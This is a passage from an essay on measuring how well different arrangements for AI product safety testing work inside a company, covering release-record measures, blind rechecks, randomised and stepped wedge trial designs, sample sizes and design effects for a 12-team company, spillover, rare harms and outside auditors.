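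Some findings are mistakes, so closing one without making a change can be correct. But reviewers at Anthropic sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so one busy person's judgment isn't enough. The company could allow a finding to be closed only when someone has tested a repair, a second person has confirmed that it was a false alarm, or a named executive has accepted the risk. If accepted risk becomes the most common reason, the teams are still finding faults but the executives have stopped acting on them, and hiring more testers will not help.

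Late notice is the easiest of these signs to measure, because it requires only the date the central team heard about a launch and the launch date. If the typical gap falls from four weeks to four days, Dana will still finish her reviews on time for a while and the backlog will look healthy, but she will have no time left to get problems fixed before launch.

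## Testing an arrangement inside one organisation

The best division of work depends on how many faults engineers catch alone and how many more they catch with a specialist's help, and both numbers vary between companies. The 12-team company could estimate them with a trial. In every team, one named engineer runs the safety evaluation. In six teams, Dana's group also coaches the engineer, helps with unclear results and follows up on unfinished work. The other six work under shared responsibility alone, but their engineers get extra protected time equal to the hours that the specialists spend on the supported teams. Without that extra time, the trial would partly measure the effect of spending more money.

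Both groups use the same tests and the same rule about who can hold a release. Releases that could cause severe harm get a full central review in both groups, because the company shouldn't withhold that review for a trial. This makes the groups more alike and any difference between them harder to find.

### Measures that come from records

The simplest measure is the share of releases that a team evaluates before launch. The software that publishes releases can supply the full list, so teams don't have to report their own. A team can still raise its share by merging three small releases into one, by calling a release a "patch" that needs no test, or by testing an easier version of the product.

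A record can also be incomplete. *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates* reports that the checklist form was in the patient's chart in 93 per cent of cases, but that staff had completed every item in only 22 per cent. The paper also discusses a study by van Klei and colleagues, in which the odds of death around the time of surgery were less than half as high when staff had completed the checklist, while an incomplete checklist brought no clear benefit. Staff may leave more items blank when an operation is urgent and the patient very ill, which could explain some of that difference. The 12-team company should count an evaluation only if the log holds a result for every test and identifies the version that customers received.

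Another check is to watch people work. Hospitals in Colorado reported that surgical checklists were standard practice, but a survey suggested that staff used them inconsistently. In *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015) therefore used trained observers, who made 854 observations in ten hospitals. An auditor could observe a few safety evaluations in the same way, though engineers will probably take more care than usual while being watched.

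A more important measure is the share of serious findings that changed the release, because it shows whether teams act on what they find. A team can raise this share by grading awkward faults as minor, by counting a new warning label as a repair, or by searching less thoroughly. A team that finds two faults and repairs both scores 100 per cent, while one that finds ten and repairs eight scores 80, although it has removed four times as many. The company should report the number of findings beside the share, and someone outside the teams should grade each fault without knowing which team it came from.

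The third measure is agreement with a blind recheck. After launch, an auditor draws a random sample of releases, and a tester who does not know which group each team is in repeats the evaluation. Drawing the sample earlier might lead teams to take special care with the chosen releases. The company should count missed faults separately, because overall agreement can be misleading when faults are rare. If the tester finds a serious fault in five of 50 releases, teams that had written "no fault" on all 50 would agree with the tester 90 per cent of the time while missing every fault.

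The tester should also add tests that the teams have not seen, in case a team has adjusted its product to pass the known ones. Incident counts are a poor substitute for any of these measures, because a team that looks harder for incidents will report more of them.

The company should choose its main measure before the trial starts. In *Effects of a Flexibility/Support Intervention on Work Performance*, Bray, Hinde and colleagues tested nine measures of employees' performance at three dates, which made 27 comparisons. If an intervention had no effect and the comparisons were unrelated, the chance of at least one falsely significant result would be 75 per cent. The only significant finding was that employees thought their managers expected them to work about an hour less a week, and its significance became borderline once the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons.

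### Assigning teams at random

Random assignment stops the teams that already care about safety from choosing central support and making it look better than it is. The company has to assign whole teams rather than individual engineers, because Dana's coaching reaches everyone who works with the engineer she coaches. *Intracluster correlation coefficients for sample size calculations related to cardiovascular disease prevention* describes the same problem when researchers add specialist nurses to medical practices.

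Kelly, Moen and colleagues (2014) show in *Changing Work and Work-Family Conflict* that a large technology employer can run such a trial. In the IT division of a Fortune 500 company, they randomly assigned 56 groups of staff to either an organisational change or their usual way of working. The change trained supervisors to support employees' personal lives and let teams rethink when and where they worked. Over six months, it modestly reduced conflict between work and family and produced larger gains in employees' control over their schedules. The interviewers who collected the data did not know which groups had received the change.

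Chance can still produce unbalanced groups, especially with only 12 teams. If four of the 12 products are much riskier than the rest, there is a 55 per cent chance that at least three of them will end up in the same group. Company representatives warned Kelly and colleagues that managers would dismiss the findings if most of the groups that changed did the same kind of work, reported to one vice-president, or were unusually large or small. The researchers adjusted the odds of each assignment to keep these features balanced.

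For 12 teams, a statistician could list all 924 ways to form two groups of six, discard the badly unbalanced ones and pick one of the rest at random. The analysis must then adjust for every feature used to balance the groups. *Mind the gap* reports that simulated trials produced too many false positives when the analysis left some of these features out.

### A staggered rollout

Dana may not have time to start with six teams at once. *The stepped wedge trial design* (Brown and Lilford, 2006) reviews stepped wedge trials, in which everyone eventually receives the change, in a random order. All 12 teams could begin under shared responsibility, with two more, chosen at random, moving to central support each month until all have it.

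Random order prevents the keenest teams from going first. The company can compare each team with its own past and with teams that are still waiting, but it needs to allow for changes that affect everyone. For example, better testing software might raise the share of evaluated releases from 60 to 70 per cent in all 12 teams halfway through the rollout. Most releases with central support would come after the change and most of the others before it, so comparing simple averages would attribute some of the software's effect to Dana. Comparing supported teams with waiting teams in the same month avoids this error.

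*Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* recommends the design mainly for changes an organisation will introduce in phases anyway, and rates it above most non-randomised evaluations. The design suits a company that has already decided on central support and wants to measure its effect. A company that is still undecided should keep two separate groups, because by the end of a staggered rollout no team is left under shared responsibility, and engineers can't unlearn what Dana has taught them.

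### Comparing before and after

The simplest method is to give every team central support and compare each team's results with its own earlier records. This removes fixed differences between teams, but it can't separate the effect of the support from the effects of anything else that changed over the same period.

*An organizational working time reduction and its impact on three domains* describes a trial of a shorter working week. Among staff who had worked 36 hours a week, conflict between work and family fell by 1.07 points before the trial began, and during the trial it was 2.32 points below its starting level. Someone who compared only the first and third surveys would have attributed the whole fall to the shorter week, although nearly half of it came before the trial. The announcement may have caused some of that early fall, if staff felt better because they were looking forward to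 the change.

Adding a comparison group helps, even without random assignment. *Evaluation of two strategies to implement physical cancer rehabilitation guidelines* compared two ways of getting nine cancer centres to follow guidelines, and did not assign them at random. However, the groups in such a study may differ from the start. Kelly and colleagues discuss an earlier study at the retailer Best Buy that had this problem. Departments there adopted a new way of working in phases, but were not randomly assigned to those phases.

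### What 240 releases can show

At four releases a month, each team makes 20 in five months, so the company makes 240. These provide less information than 240 unrelated releases would, because releases from one team resemble each other. If a team has evaluated its last 19 releases, it will probably evaluate the next one too.

Statisticians describe this resemblance with the intracluster correlation, the share of all variation in results that comes from differences between teams. It is 0 if releases from the same team are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they are identical. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give the standard correction, called the design effect:

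design effect = 1 + (releases per team − 1) × correlation

With 20 releases per team and a correlation of 0.1 within teams, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The 240 releases therefore provide as much information as about 83 independent ones, or about 41 in each group.

The number needed depends on the size of the difference. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs about

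7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

unrelated releases, where p₁ and p₂ are the shares evaluated in the two groups. For a rise from 60 to 80 per cent, this gives 7.85 × 0.40 ÷ 0.04, or about 78. For a rise from 50 to 80 per cent, it gives about 36. With 41 per group, the company could find the very large difference but would often miss the other one, although 20 percentage points is a substantial improvement.

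The company will have to guess the correlation until it has some data. *Clustering of continuous and binary outcomes at the general practice level* cites a review that found a median of 0.045 in primary care, with a range from 0 to 0.28. The study of nine cancer centres assumed 0.1 and observed values of up to 0.091. But *Sample size determination for external pilot cluster randomised trials* reports that the correlation tends to be higher for what staff do than for what happens to patients. In one large set of measures of maternity care, a quarter of the values were above 0.33. Running an evaluation is something staff do, so 0.1 may be too low.

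| Correlation | Design effect | Equivalent unrelated releases per group | Enough for 60% to 80% (needs 78)? | Enough for 50% to 80% (needs 36)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.38 | 87 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.05 | 1.95 | 62 | No | Yes |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 41 | No | Yes |
| 0.33 | 7.27 | 17 | No | No |

Running the trial for longer cannot always make up for having too few teams. *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) gives a quick check for trials with a fixed number of teams. The number of teams per group must be greater than the number of unrelated releases needed, multiplied by the correlation. For a rise from 60 to 80 per cent, that is 78 × 0.1 = 7.8. The company has only six teams per group, so no number of releases would be enough. For a rise from 50 to 80 per cent, the result is 3.6, so six teams per group can be enough.

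Even 40 teams can be too few. Hemming and colleagues describe a planned trial of support workers for new mothers, with 20 midwifery teams in each group. The trial could detect a rise in breastfeeding from 40 to 50 per cent if the correlation within teams was 0.005, but not if it was 0.07. Similar trials had produced values across that range.

These formulas also slightly underestimate how many teams a small trial needs, because they assume enough teams for the averages to follow a bell curve. Rutterford and colleagues include a related formula that adds one team per group to correct for this. Detecting the rise from 50 to 80 per cent takes 5.2 teams per group without the addition and 6.2 with it, which is slightly more than the company has. A careless analysis can also find effects that don't exist. *Increased risk of type I errors in cluster randomised trials* (Kahan, Forbes and colleagues,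 2016) examines this danger in trials with small or medium numbers of clusters.

A safe method is to calculate one percentage for each team and compare the two sets of six with a t-test, a standard test for small samples. The observed gap would have to be at least 22 points to be statistically significant. The company would therefore detect a real rise from 60 to 80 per cent only if chance variation made it look larger, which would happen about 45 per cent of the time.

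A statistically insignificant result wouldn't show that the arrangements are equally good. If teams with central support evaluated 70 per cent of their releases and the others evaluated 60 per cent, central support could plausibly be anywhere from 13 percentage points worse to 33 points better.

The company can improve its chances of detecting an effect by recording every team's results for several months before the trial. Rutterford and colleagues say that adjusting for such earlier results is arguably the strongest way to reduce the correlation. If it fell from 0.1 to 0.05, the same 240 releases would give as much information as 62 independent releases per group, instead of 41.

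The share of serious findings that changed the release matters more, but it is much harder to compare. If one release in six produces a serious finding, each group will have only 20 findings in five months, equivalent to about 16 unrelated ones after the correction. With so few, the company could detect only a very large difference between the groups.

### Spillover, novelty and interruptions

The engineers in the two groups work for the same company and some have lunch together, so if Dana gives a supported team a useful guide to the tests, a copy may reach the other group within a week. If central support raised the share of evaluated releases from 60 to 80 per cent, but leaked advice raised the other group's share to 70, the company would need about 290 unrelated releases per group to detect the difference, instead of 78. Repairs can spill over too, because fixing a fault that Dana finds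 in the shared AI model removes it from all 12 products.

Kelly and colleagues limited spillover by treating some teams that worked closely on the same software as a single group. If the 12-team company did the same and four pairs of its teams shared code, it would have only eight units to assign instead of 12.

People may also behave differently because the arrangement is new or because someone is studying them. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (Brandebusemeyer, 2026) reports that taking part in a field study made professional developers more aware of AI tools and more deliberate in using them. If both groups in the 12-team company get the same attention from the people measuring them, the effect of being studied should largely cancel out, but excitement about the new specialist will not, because only one group has a specialist.

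The company should therefore look at the last two months separately from the first two. A benefit that shrinks from 25 points to 5 suggests a novelty effect. The early months can also understate a benefit, because learning a new routine takes time. Bray and colleagues expected little change in performance in the first six months of the IT trial and followed staff for 18 months. A staggered rollout can help because, by the end, some teams have had support for much longer than others.

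Few companies go that long without reorganising. During the IT trial, employees learned that another firm was going to buy their company. The main analysis excluded eight people who had moved to managers already taking part in the change, and 15 others never received their invitations because of a staff error. Losing 23 people out of more than 700 did little damage, but the 12-team company would lose a large part of its trial if two of its teams merged halfway through. The company should decide in advance to analyse every team in the group it was randomly assigned to, even if the team later gets the other group's support.

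### Harms too rare to count

Suppose one release in 1,000 causes severe harm and central support would halve that rate. Detecting the improvement would take about 47,000 releases in each group, even if the outcomes of releases from the same team were independent. Six teams that make 24 releases a month between them would need more than 160 years to make that many.

Even if central support achieves nothing, there is a 79 per cent chance of no severe incident in the actual trial of 240 releases. The company would learn very little from a clean record, because the true rate could still be as high as about one severe incident in 80 releases. The company could test its defences more directly by planting a dangerous fault in a copy of a product that customers can't reach, then recording whether the team finds it and whether anyone holds the release. Such exercises only cover dangers that someone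 has already thought of.

### More companies and outside auditors

With 20 releases per team and a correlation of 0.1, detecting a rise from 60 to 80 per cent takes about 13 teams per group. Two companies with 12 teams each would fall just short, so the test would need three. Detecting a rise from 60 to 70 per cent would take about 53 teams per group, or nine companies of that size. Each company should randomly assign its own teams, so that differences in wealth or culture between companies do not distort the comparison. If central support works much better in some companies than in others, the test will need more teams.

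Organisational trials of this size exist, though mostly outside the technology industry. The study of the IT division was part of a larger project at two employers in different industries. The project's data are available to other researchers through the Work, Family & Health Network's *Work, Family & Health Study and Network*. *Interventions Intended to Improve the Well‐Being at Work of Nurses* describes a trial of the same programme in 30 American nursing homes, with 15 in each group. It also describes an Australian trial of a leadership programme for middle managers in 12 residential and 12 community care services.

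Including more teams would also help show who benefits. Kelly and colleagues describe a study in which Hammer and colleagues tested supervisor training in 12 grocery stores. Employees whose family lives had interfered most with their work reported more job satisfaction than similar staff in stores without the training, while those with little interference reported less. Central support might likewise help a struggling team and irritate one that already tests well, but six teams per group are too few to show this.

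Companies that want to pool their results need to agree on definitions first. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) combined 14 studies of software developers. Nine of the 14 measured the time taken to finish a task, four counted saved changes to the code and one counted lines of code. Someone can finish a task faster while writing fewer lines, so an average across these measures is hard to interpret. A pooled trial of safety work would have the same problem if one company counted every minor update as a release and another counted only major versions.

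Outside auditors could apply the same definitions everywhere, keep the random order secret until each team starts, draw the sample for the blind recheck, and publish the result even if it embarrasses the executives who chose the arrangement. A trial of a well-being course had some of these protections. *Effectiveness of an Energy Management Training Course on Employee Well-Being* reports that an independent statistician assigned eight worksites to the course and four to a waiting list, and that university researchers enrolled and assessed the participants without the sponsors' involvement.

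To do the same at an AI company, auditors would need the complete release log, the raw test results, the exact version of each product that customers received and staff messages about disputed findings.
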